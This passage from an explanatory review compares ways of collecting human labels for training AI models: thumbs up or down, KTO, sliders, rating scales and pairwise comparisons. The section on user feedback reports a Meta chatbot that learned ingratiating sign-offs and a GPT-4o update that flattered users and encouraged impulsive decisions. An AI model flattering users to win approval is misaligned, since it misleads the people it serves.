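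Finer labels also leave more to gain from combining people's answers in more sophisticated ways than simple averaging. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand use an 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they feel discussing politics with relatives of other generations. The researchers then grouped the same answers into five categories and, separately, into two. They used up to 18 people's answers to predict how another 19 had answered, first by simple averaging with an adjustment towards the typical pattern of answers, and then with a small neural network trained for the task.

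To predict as well as averaging people's ratings did, the network needed 54% fewer people on the 11-point scale and 44% fewer on the 5-point scale. On the two-point scale it had almost no advantage, needing about 17 people to match the average of 18 people's ratings. This is probably because a network can learn how harsh each person is from how low her ratings go. If a strict labeller gives a response 2 out of 5, others will probably like it more than one she gives 1, but on a two-point scale both become a thumbs down.

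The gain was smaller when Kagrecha and colleagues scored the methods in a way closer to how developers train reward models, at 29% fewer people with a 5-point scale and 36% fewer with an 11-point scale. The network also has to be trained on answers from extra people. In their worked example with 10,000 items and a 5-point scale, counting those answers reduces the saving from 29% to 20%. The workers were also reporting their own attitudes rather than judging responses, and each of them answered every question. A company that collects an occasional thumbs up or thumbs down from millions of users rarely has enough labels from one person to learn how strict that person is.

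### When labellers use only the ends

A thumbs up or down loses a lot of information under a bell curve because many impressions fall close to the dividing line. If impressions form two clumps with little between them, a line through the gap loses much less. Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) found what looks like such a case in *IntelliAsk*, while training a model to ask the kind of questions that a good peer reviewer asks about a research paper. They first rated questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding (whether a question refers to what is in the paper). After a quarter of the work, more than 85% of the ratings were 1s or 5s. They replaced the scale with a yes or no for each quality, which they also considered less ambiguous.

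That was a reasonable decision for their project, but it is weak evidence that labellers in general don't need the middle of a scale. The labellers were the researchers themselves, and a few people who favour the ends of a scale would produce the same pattern. The three qualities also suit a yes or no better than overall helpfulness does, since a question either cites something specific in the paper or doesn't. The 15% of ratings in between may also have included the borderline cases, where a finer label is most useful. Still, other projects could follow their example and pilot a five-point scale before choosing thumbs, because a pilot with only thumbs can't show whether labellers would have used the middle.

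The final ratings also illustrate the off-centre problem. Questions written by human reviewers passed on effort 54% of the time, on evidence 46% and on grounding 57%, all close to 50%, where a yes or no works best. Questions from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, passed on each quality only 1% or 2% of the time. The labels clearly show that the human questions were better, but it would take many labels to detect a modest improvement in Qwen's.

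Asking three yes-or-no questions after one reading is a good compromise when reading takes most of the time. Sharma and colleagues' labellers read each paper in full, so the second and third answers added very little time. Adding the three answers together gives a 4-point scale, from 0 to 3, made of simple decisions.

### Training on thumbs without pairs

The Bradley–Terry model needs two responses to the same prompt, but a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down has usually seen only one. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to train on such unpaired labels. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists who developed prospect theory. The theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

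KTO doesn't use a reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, as an earlier method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) does with comparisons. Both methods start from how much more probable training has made a response:

r = log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π and π₀ are again the probabilities that the current and starting models assign to response y. The KTO loss for a single label is

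- thumbs up: λ_up × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]
- thumbs down: λ_down × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the two λs are weights. The reference point z is the average r of the current model's own responses. Suppose β is 0.1, both weights are 1, and a response's r is 8 above z. The loss is 0.31 if the response got a thumbs up and 0.69 if it got a thumbs down. Training to reduce the loss makes the response more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

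The reference point, z, replaces the missing second response. If the model raises r for every response, z rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the approved responses. Calculating z exactly would require generating new text at every step, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt.

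Two features of the loss make it suitable for thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. First, its weights can correct an imbalance between the two. If there is one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, the researchers recommend giving each thumbs up 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs down. This can't restore the information lost when the cutoff between up and down is off-centre. Second, the loss levels off at both ends, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has little effect on it. That protects the model from careless clicks, but correct labels that are hard to learn from can also have little effect.

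Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter model, they discarded 90% of the approved responses, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the data. In another, they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. A GPT-4 judge preferred KTO's output to a reference response 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. Each figure is uncertain by nearly four points, so the result is better described as a tie.

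Most of the labels in these experiments came from comparisons, so the results don't show that thumbs are as good as comparisons. The researchers took pairs in which one response had won, and counted the winner as a thumbs up and the loser as a thumbs down. Each of these pairs therefore produced one thumbs up and one thumbs down, even when both responses were good or both were bad. A real user's standard stays roughly fixed, so two good responses both get a thumbs up. Keeping only one response per prompt removes the pair from the training data, but the label still depends on how that response compared with another. The experiments are good evidence that an algorithm can learn from unpaired binary labels, but they provide little evidence about how informative people's own thumbs are.

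Later results are mixed. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) compares KTO with RDRO, the paper's own method for binary labels, and with DPO, trained on the same data in its original pairs. The table shows the percentage of the time an AI judge preferred the trained model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length.

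| Starting model | KTO | RDRO | DPO (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 8.2 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 12.8 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 13.9 | 17.1 | 16.0 |

Pairs were clearly better for the Qwen models and worse for the smaller Llama model. On a second dataset, where each prompt had only one response, either good or bad, KTO scored 9.3 with the largest model and RDRO scored 17.3. That dataset is closer to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although GPT-3.5 supplied its labels. KTO may also have been at a disadvantage because Takahashi and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues report a KTO score of 18.9 on the same benchmark for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using their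 recommended settings and different data.

Other researchers have changed the loss or the type of model. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes binary classifier optimisation, which trains the language model as a classifier that separates thumbs up from thumbs down. Lowering the classifier's loss also lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, which links the method in theory to training on comparisons. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to a model that doesn't write text from left to right. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the original 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another. Here too, at least part of the data began as comparisons.

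### Thumbs that users give for free

The budget calculation reverses when the company doesn't pay people to read responses. Users of a chat assistant read them anyway, so each thumbs up or down costs the company almost nothing, and a large number of ratings can make up for how little information each one provides. A finer scale might even reduce the total information collected if it discouraged users from rating.

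Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried this at Meta with an even simpler label, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. If a heart meant that a response was above some quality threshold, that threshold would be about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and each message, with or without a heart, would carry about 1% of the information in an unrounded rating. A service with ten million messages a day would still collect the equivalent of more than 100,000 unrounded ratings daily.

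But hearts reflect more than quality. Han and colleagues found them clustered in certain kinds of conversation, including personal writing and emotional bonding with the AI, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. The researchers counted every message without a heart as a negative example, although most users who don't click have expressed no opinion. The resulting reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals, because people seldom give hearts to refusals.

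Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts. Han and colleagues then trained chatbots with the heart score as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. But the labels were a better guide to what users would click than to what they needed. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, its helpfulness scores fell (more so with the larger weight), and under strong optimisation it learned to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

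OpenAI ran into a related problem in a public product. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings were "likely amplifying the shift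 we saw".

In its account, OpenAI doesn't blame the two-point format for this, though other people sometimes do. Neither a thumb nor a single 7-point rating can record that a response was pleasant but wrong, and a user who gave flattery a thumbs up would probably also give it a 6 or a 7. Before the release, OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users, using thumbs, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use, and the results looked good. OpenAI doesn't say how each measure came out, but the overall result suggests that users' liking for agreeable responses wasn't confined to one format. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

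In any format, differences in who chooses to click can distort the labels. Suppose 70% of readers like a response and the rest dislike it, but one in 1,000 of those who like it clicks, compared with one in 200 of those who dislike it. Out of 100,000 readers, 70 give a thumbs up and 150 a thumbs down, so a response that most people liked has an approval rate of 32%. Collecting more ratings in the same way would make this figure more precise without correcting it. If the distortion were the same for every response, their ranking would stay the same. The ranking can change when a response affects who clicks. For example, a warm farewell might prompt people to leave a heart.

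To separate these effects, a company could ask for labels on randomly chosen conversations, using thumbs for half of them and a 7-point scale for the other half. Comparing the two halves would show the effect of the format, as long as nearly everyone answered. The company could then measure the effect of self-selection by comparing the requested thumbs with the ones users volunteer. If users who were asked for labels favoured flattery just as strongly in both formats, the cause would be their own preferences, and the company would need labels from people who check whether the response is right.

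## Does a slider give better labels than a row of buttons?

In most experiments, a slider produces labels no better than those from a row of buttons. A slider from 0 to 100 lets a labeller record about a hundred levels of quality, compared with two for a thumbs up or down, but it also adds some risks that buttons don't have.

Survey researchers distinguish sliders from visual analogue scales, although many people confuse the two. On a slider, the labeller drags a handle from a starting position to the point she wants. A visual analogue scale is a line with a description at each end, and she marks it with one click. Psychologists introduced it in 1921 so that factory foremen could rate their workers, and for decades someone had to measure each mark with a ruler.

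Replacing buttons with a slider can change the hand movement, the starting position and the number of scale points. Only extra scale points can make a label more detailed, and many sliders in surveys offer only five or seven positions, so they record no more detail than buttons do.

### What the starting position does

Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud (2015), in *Are Sliders Too Slick for Surveys?*, tested slider starting positions on 3,598 members of an American consumer panel, about a third each on phones, tablets and computers. They answered 22 questions, mostly about their car insurer. The researchers randomly assigned them buttons or a slider whose handle began at the left, in the middle, at the right or outside the scale. The scales had 5 or 11 points, with or without numbers. The researchers told slider users to click the handle if it was already at their answer.

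Many people apparently ignored that instruction. Those whose handle started on the right, the favourable end, left an average of seven or eight of the 22 questions unanswered. About 60% of all the answers people gave were high, so the handle was often already where they wanted it and they moved on. When Buskirk and colleagues counted each unanswered question as the starting value, the differences in average scores between formats almost disappeared on the 5-point scale. On the 11-point scale this sometimes overcorrected, so people must have left some questions unanswered for other reasons.

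When a labeller leaves the handle untouched, software can record a missing answer, as it did here, or record the starting position as a real answer. The second is riskier for a labelling project. Staff can ask again for a missing label, but they can't tell a deliberate 50 from an untouched slider recorded as 50, and a reward model would learn from both.

Forcing people to touch the handle solves only part of the problem. In an earlier experiment that Buskirk and colleagues describe, people had to confirm every answer, and those whose handle started at the right end still chose high answers more often than others did. Starting the handle outside the scale works better. In the insurance survey, this version produced about as few missing answers as buttons did and similar average scores on most measures, but it takes up more screen space.

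Displaying numbers made no significant difference to missing answers, completion times or the answers people chose. But marks on a continuous line can have a large effect on answers. In *The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders*, Matejka, Glueck and colleagues (2016) asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how black 50 evenly spaced shades of grey were. The researchers call their scale a slider, but workers answered with one click. When the line had five tick marks, the middle one received more than 5.5 times as many clicks as it would have if clicks were evenly spread, although the marker didn't snap to the ticks. With 21 ticks, the middle one received 2.2 times as many. A labeller who rounds to the nearest of five ticks is giving a 5-point rating, even though the scale appears to have a hundred points.

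Touch screens make some of these problems worse. When the slider's handle started at the right, phone users left more questions unanswered than computer users did. But among people who had answered the main questions with a slider and had a preference, 79% of phone users preferred sliders to buttons, compared with 31% of computer users. Labellers who read long responses on a computer might therefore prefer buttons.

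### Time, drop-out and measurement quality

Early web experiments found drawbacks to sliders and continuous lines. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Visual Analog Scales*, Couper, Tourangeau and colleagues (2006) asked people how far genes or the environment cause various behaviours. People answered by marking a visual analogue scale, selecting a button or typing a number. The spread of answers was similar in all three formats, but the visual analogue scale took longer and had more missing answers.

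*Sliders for the Smart* (Funke, Reips and Thomas, 2011) reports the largest disadvantage for sliders. The study randomly assigned 779 people to rate two ideas for health products with either a 7-point slider or seven buttons. During the experiment, 20 of the 391 slider users (5.1%) quit, compared with 3 of the 388 button users (0.8%), an odds ratio of 6.9. Among those who finished, slider users took an average of 35.4 seconds for the two ratings and button users took 15.8, a difference of nearly ten seconds per rating.

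Funke and colleagues argue that sliders were especially difficult for people with less education, but their data are too sparse to show that education changed the effect. Among people without a college degree, the odds of quitting were 5.5 times as high with a slider as with buttons. The same calculation from their table gives 3.9 for graduates, but only five graduates quit, four with sliders and one with buttons. Six of the 23 people who quit had no education level recorded.

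Old software probably caused much of the delay. Funke and colleagues ran their survey in December 2001 with sliders written in Java, which the browser had to load separately, and Couper and colleagues' scales also used Java. In Buskirk and colleagues' 2014 survey, people typically took 125 seconds to answer the 22 questions with buttons and 134 seconds with a slider that started at the left, a difference of about 0.4 seconds per question that was not statistically significant. Sliders didn't noticeably increase drop-out either, although it ranged from 4% on computers to 17% on phones.

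Newer experiments still found problems with dragging. In *A Web Experiment Showing Negative Effects of Slider Scales* (Funke, 2016), people answered by dragging a slider, clicking on a line (a visual analogue scale) or choosing from three, five or seven buttons. Sliders took longer, lowered the response rate, especially on mobile devices, and changed both the make-up of the sample and the distribution of answers. Visual analogue scales and buttons had none of these effects. *Sliders, visual analogue scales, or buttons* (Toepoel and Funke, 2018) also found that dragging performed worse than clicking a line or a button, with scales of up to 5, 7 or 11 points. These comparisons suggest that the problems come more from dragging the handle than from the line itself.

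One experiment found no significant difference in response rate or completion time between sliders and buttons, but it was small. Roster, Lucianetti and Albaum (2015), in *Exploring Slider vs. Categorical Response Formats in Web-Based Surveys*, invited 120 Italian managers to complete a survey with 5-point sliders or buttons. The response rate was 60% for sliders and 63% for buttons, and the average completion time was 5.93 minutes for sliders and 4.95 for buttons. Judging by the reported test statistic, the time difference is uncertain by more than three minutes either way, so sliders could have nearly doubled the time or reduced it.

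Few experiments test whether sliders produce better answers than buttons. Bosch, Revilla and colleagues (2019) ran two multitrait–multimethod experiments on this in a Norwegian panel recruited by random sampling, reported in *Measurement Reliability, Validity, and Quality of Slider Versus Radio Button Scales*. In this design, people answer questions on several topics in more than one format, and researchers use the correlations between answers to separate opinions from random error and from the effect of the format.

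Sliders and buttons gave quite similar quality when a sizeable share of participants used phones. Sliders also worked when nobody used a phone, but in that case Bosch and colleagues recommend starting the marker in the middle rather than at the left. In Buskirk and colleagues' survey, however, starting it in the middle caused many missing answers. Both findings can be true, because the recorded answers can be good even when many others are missing. Bosch and colleagues saw no need to replace buttons with sliders, since sliders did not improve quality much.

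### Reliability from five points to a continuous line

Recording finer differences might improve labels even if dragging doesn't. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, tested this with 3,434 Taiwanese students, aged about 14, who answered 60 questions about career interests. Most groups answered the same questions in two formats in one session, and each group shared a format with the next, so the researchers could link scales ranging from five points to a continuous line. Students placed an icon on the scale in every format, so the experiment compares levels of detail and doesn't test sliders against buttons.

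The researchers used a statistical model that can analyse continuous answers without first sorting them into categories. It estimates each student's interest and the error in that estimate. Reliability is the share of the variance in the estimates that isn't due to error. The table shows the average reliability across the questionnaire's six kinds of interest, each measured with ten questions.

| Scale points | Average reliability |
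|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 0.83 |
| 13 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.87 |
| Continuous line | 0.88 |

Yang and colleagues found that reliability rose quickly as the number of scale points increased to about 7.6, then stayed almost level up to 20 points, but was higher for the two finest scales. Simms and colleagues, however, found no gain from a continuous line. Yang and colleagues suggest that earlier studies underestimated continuous scales, partly because researchers grouped the answers into categories before analysing them.

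But finer recording alone probably can't explain the rise. In Yang and colleagues' simulation of an 11-question test with 200 people, reliability increased from 0.848 with seven points to 0.856 with a continuous line. The increase among the real students was about ten times as large. One possible reason is that different classes used the different formats, so the students who used the finest scales may have answered more consistently anyway. Another is that some people habitually favour the ends of a scale, which raises Cronbach's alpha and may raise this measure of reliability too.

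### Why a slider did well in text annotation

The best result for sliders comes from a task closer to labelling. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how positive or negative 100 Amazon product reviews were, using seven buttons, a slider or a visual analogue scale. They collected ten ratings of each review in each format. In other versions of each format, workers rated positive and negative feelings separately. In the table, agreement is the intraclass correlation for one person's rating, and accuracy is the correlation between the average of ten ratings and the reviewer's own star rating of the product.

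| Format | Agreement, one question | Agreement, separate questions | Accuracy, one question | Accuracy, separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven buttons | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Visual analogue scale | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With one question, the slider was the fastest format overall and tied with buttons on agreement and accuracy. The researchers also compared one randomly chosen rating per review with a ranking that workers had built by repeatedly choosing the most and least positive of four reviews. Slider ratings correlated more closely with this ranking than ratings from the other formats did.

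The visual analogue scale's lower agreement is surprising, because clicking a line did better than dragging a slider in the survey experiments. The gap of 0.10 is about twice its standard error if all the ratings are independent, but they probably aren't, since one careless worker can affect many reviews. The gap disappears when people answer separate questions, and averaging ten ratings makes the three formats almost equally accurate.

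*Baby Bear* contradicts the survey results less than it seems to, because the harm the surveys found was mostly missing answers and drop-out. A survey panellist can skip a question with little consequence, but a paid worker normally has to finish the task. The slider in *Baby Bear* also didn't have to load through 2001 software. It may have been faster partly because workers using the buttons had to distinguish between seven verbal labels, such as "moderately negative".

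Practice and equipment may have helped too. Mechanical Turk workers often use web forms, and many work on a computer, where a mouse gives them fine control, but *Baby Bear* doesn't report which devices they used. Practice could also make sliders less appealing. Roster and colleagues describe a Dutch experiment in which people found dragging more pleasant than clicking at first, but those who had to drag again in a second survey enjoyed it less. For a labeller with several hundred responses to rate, the novelty would wear off quickly.

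Label quality also depends on the task. Sentiment fits naturally on a line because it has two clear ends and a neutral middle, and a product review is usually quick to read. Han, Yu and colleagues also had workers use the slider to rate 8,000 chat responses written by people and models. When several workers rated the same response, their ratings correlated at only about 0.3. That is closer to the reliability of 0.24 that Broukhim and colleagues found for a single slider rating of a chatbot's text. Both figures are low, so the difficulty of judging chat responses seems to matter much more than the choice between a slider and buttons.

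### Is 73 more precise than 4 out of 5?

People can place a slider accurately when they know what number they want. In *Accuracy and Consistency of Visual Analog Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Cloos, Siepe and colleagues, 2025), Norwegian adults had one attempt to enter exactly 31 on a 0–100 slider, and 87% landed between 30 and 32. The participants had just finished a month of phone surveys, so they were well practised.

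It is harder to show that a person's judgement is equally precise. Cloos and colleagues also asked participants before and after that month how happy or sad various events would make people feel, and the median change was between 0 and 5 points. But increases and decreases cancel out in this figure. If half the participants had moved up by 20 points and half down by 20, the median change could still be zero.

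Buskirk and colleagues provide a better test, because they asked people about their overall satisfaction with their insurer twice in one survey, once with a slider and once with buttons. The two answers matched exactly 80% of the time on the 5-point scale and 56% of the time on the 11-point scale. That seems to show that people were less consistent on the longer scale, but the same change of mind is more likely to cross a boundary when the categories are narrower. If two impressions differ by D, and the categories have width w, the chance that both fall in the same category is

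1 − |D|/w

as long as |D| is smaller than w, and zero otherwise. This assumes that impressions are equally likely to fall anywhere within a category. Suppose that D follows a bell curve with an average size of about 4 points out of 100. The formula then predicts 56% exact matches on the 11-point scale and 79% on the 5-point scale, almost the same as the real figures. People may therefore have been about equally consistent on both.

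By this estimate, someone who gives a rating of 73 would typically give one about 4 points higher or lower if asked again a few minutes later. Some people would change their rating much more. On the 11-point scale, 11% of repeated answers differed by two points or more, which is more than the bell curve predicts.

If impressions range from 0 to 100, a 5-point scale groups those from 60 to 80 into a single category, 4. This rounding adds an error with a variance of about w²/12, where w is the width of a category. With five points, w is 20 and the variance is 33, for a standard deviation of 5.8. Whether the rounding error matters depends on how much error the rating already contains.

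| Error before rounding (standard deviation, out of 100) | Extra variance with 5 points | With 7 points | With 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 133% | 68% | 28% |
| 10 | 33% | 17% | 7% |
| 17 | 12% | 6% | 2% |

The last row is probably closest to single ratings of chat responses by different labellers. With a reliability of 0.24, about three quarters of the variance comes from the labellers and chance. If the ratings have a total standard deviation of 20, that part has a standard deviation of about 17. A slider would then avoid only the 12% of extra variance that a 5-point scale adds, and a 7-point scale would add half as much.

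The first two rows are more relevant when one careful labeller rates both responses A and B, because her strictness cancels out when the scores are compared. If she gives A 73 and B 65 on a slider, a 5-point scale would lose that difference by recording both as 4. The difference is useful only if she would usually put A ahead when rating the pair again.

For most labelling, then, a slider rating of 73 is more detailed than 4 out of 5 but only slightly more precise. Seven or more buttons would be a sensible default. A project that needs finer ratings could use a line without tick marks and show no marker until the labeller clicks, which removes the starting position. It could first run the same kind of repeat test as for choosing between five and seven points, to check whether labellers reproduce the small differences they record on the line.

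## Is it faster and more accurate to compare two responses than to score each one?

Comparing two responses often takes less time than scoring both, and people tend to agree more when they compare. But a comparison records less information than two scores, and it saves the most time on tasks where scoring is unusually laborious. For long chat responses, comparing probably saves little time, so it is worth choosing mainly if it makes the labels more accurate.

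### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both formats on seven tasks. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 Mechanical Turk workers to either a scoring or a comparison version. Workers who scored typed a number for every item, such as the fraction of a box that a circle filled or the distance between two American cities. Workers who compared saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger value.

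To measure accuracy the same way in both versions, the researchers converted the typed numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. They counted a tie as half an error. For the last two tasks in the table, which had no correct answers, the error columns show how often workers disagreed with each other.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
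|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

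In every task, comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring. This is surprising if people compare two items by mentally scoring each one and picking the higher score. Comparisons made that way should be no more accurate than sorting people's scores, because processing data can't add information to it (the data processing inequality).

Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by scoring each one first. Someone can see that one circle is larger than another without knowing whether it fills 30% or 35% of the box, and choosing a number adds an error that the comparison avoids. Seeing the items side by side may also help, because it makes differences easier to notice. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

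It probably exaggerates the advantage of comparing over using a rating scale, though. Workers who scored had to type open-ended numbers, which is harder than choosing one of seven buttons. They had to check every word to count the misspellings in a paragraph, whereas workers who compared could skim two paragraphs and guess which had more. When the scorers' distance estimates were converted into comparisons, 46% were wrong, barely better than guessing, so typing a mileage seems to have been a poor way to express what they knew. Comparing saved the smallest proportion of time on search results and taglines, the two tasks most like judging chat responses.

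Workers who compared may also have given fewer answers. If each of the 20 search results appeared in only one pair, they made ten choices at about 10.5 seconds each, while the scorers typed 20 numbers at about 9.3 seconds each. Comparing would then have been faster for the whole set but slower per answer. The same would be true of the circles and taglines, but for the piano notes the time per answer would be about equal.

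### When is one comparison worth more than two scores?

Even a perfectly accurate comparison gives only one bit of information, which of the two responses is better. Shah and colleagues worked out whether comparisons can still be the better choice. Suppose we want to estimate the quality of m items from n labels. Each score has a random error with variance σ_s². In a comparison, the labeller perceives the difference in quality between two items with a random error of variance σ_c² and picks the one that seems better.

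Their theorem concerns the average squared error per item that the best estimation method can guarantee, whatever the items' true qualities are:

- scores: σ_s² × m/n
- comparisons: between 0.0008κ × σ_c² × m/n and (5/κ²) × σ_c² × m/n

Here κ is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the best item the project might encounter beats the worst. The theorem assumes that labels are spread evenly over the items or pairs and that n is large.

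With m items and n labels, the errors from scoring and from comparing are both proportional to m/n, so which format is more accurate depends on how noisy the labels are, not on how many items or labels there are. Comparisons are more accurate if they are precise enough, even though each provides only one bit.

The theorem doesn't give a practical threshold because its upper and lower bounds are too far apart. The largest possible value of κ is 0.25, so comparisons are certain to be more accurate only if the variance of scores is at least 80 times that of comparisons, and scores are certain to be more accurate only if their variance is less than 0.0002 times that of comparisons. Almost any real project lies in between. The theorem also compares equal numbers of labels, regardless of how long each takes.

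For two responses of similar quality, the earlier rounding calculation gives a more useful threshold. Suppose the same labeller judges both A and B, and her impression of each has a random error with variance σ². If she reports both impressions exactly, the difference between them has an error variance of 2σ². If she reports only which response seems better, she is effectively giving a thumbs up or down to that difference. This keeps 0.64 of the information, while two ratings on a 7-point scale keep 0.96. A comparison is therefore worth more than the two ratings only if comparing reduces the error variance by at least a third:

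1 − 0.64/0.96 = 0.33

This assumes that she is judging the same thing in both formats, although people sometimes contradict their own scores when they compare.

If different people rate responses A and B, the difference in their strictness adds noise that one person's comparison would avoid. Comparisons could then be more accurate than ratings even if comparing doesn't make anyone's judgement more precise, provided that strictness accounts for more than about a third of the noise in the ratings.

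Comparisons provide the least information about the size of a gap in quality when one response is obviously better, because labellers would make almost the same choices if the gap were wider. Thumbs-up/down ratings similarly provide little information when nearly everyone approves.

Shah and colleagues also tested the trade-off on real labels. For three of their tasks, they selected five workers at random from each version and used those workers' labels to estimate the true values, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The table shows averages over 100 such selections. Kendall's tau measures how closely the estimated order matches the correct one. It is 1 for the correct order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the exact reverse.

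| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |

Comparisons produced a better order in all three tasks, but they clearly reduced the squared error only for distances. For piano notes and spelling mistakes, the differences in squared error were small compared with the variation between selections of workers.

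The researchers recommend collecting a few labels in both formats on items with known answers and measuring the noise in each before choosing a format. A chat project could do this with factual questions, although labellers might be more or less accurate on those than on requests for advice or creative writing.

### Counting labels or counting clips

In an experiment with videos, people gave ratings faster than comparisons. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to train simulated robots by judging one- or two-second clips. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order. On average, they gave 14.03 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons a minute.

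White and colleagues conclude that ratings are more efficient, but people judged 24% more clips per minute when they compared, because 8.7 comparisons a minute cover 17.4 clips. The better format depends on what the project needs to know. Finding out which of two clips is better takes either one comparison (about 6.9 seconds) or two ratings (about 8.6 seconds). If the project needs to know whether a clip is acceptable, it can use one rating, but a comparison can't show that.

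The task also affected labelling speed. For a simulated cheetah that had to run to the right, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, so ratings were faster by either measure. White and colleagues think this was because many of the paired clips were very similar. Pairing clips that differ obviously could save time, but each choice would provide less information, since comparisons can be most informative when the clips are similar.

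People also found comparing more demanding and discouraging, and they felt more successful when giving ratings. But they liked the two formats equally, and one participant preferred comparing because it was more challenging. These results conflict with the common claim that comparing is easier, which Shah and colleagues repeat. A good-or-bad rating is about the simplest possible, so participants might have felt differently about a 7-point scale.

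The robots trained on ratings performed about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. The number of clips alone doesn't explain this, because two good-or-bad ratings give at most about as much information about the difference between two similar clips as one comparison, and they took participants longer. Ratings may have helped because they also show when both clips are bad, which can help an algorithm early in training. But only seven people took part in each of the two tests that had a numerical score. The advantage of ratings was clearest among the three best participants in each test and in single runs labelled by one of the researchers.

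### Lawyers judging long documents

Among studies of long documents, an experiment with lawyers found the largest advantage for comparisons. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief, using different prompts to produce work of excellent, good or intermediate quality. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the documents. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents one at a time or compared three such documents in every possible pair.

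The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per score. Both methods used three labels to cover three documents, so comparing was also faster per document. The rankings from comparisons also matched the intended order of quality much more closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the scores.

These figures don't show that comparing is faster or more accurate than using a simple rating scale. The lawyers who scored documents used a rubric, a detailed list of criteria with points added for required content and subtracted for errors. Checking a document against many criteria takes much longer than choosing a number from 1 to 7. The rubrics may also have measured the wrong things. The prompts varied qualities such as depth and nuance, but documents of different quality received the same points on about three quarters of the criteria.

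The difference between individual judgements was also much smaller than the correlations suggest. A single comparison favoured the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time, while two rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. The correlations are further apart because they combine many judgements, which turns a moderate advantage into a large one. Each task had an average of 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If every judgement were independent, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time for comparisons and 64% of the time for pairs of rubric scores.

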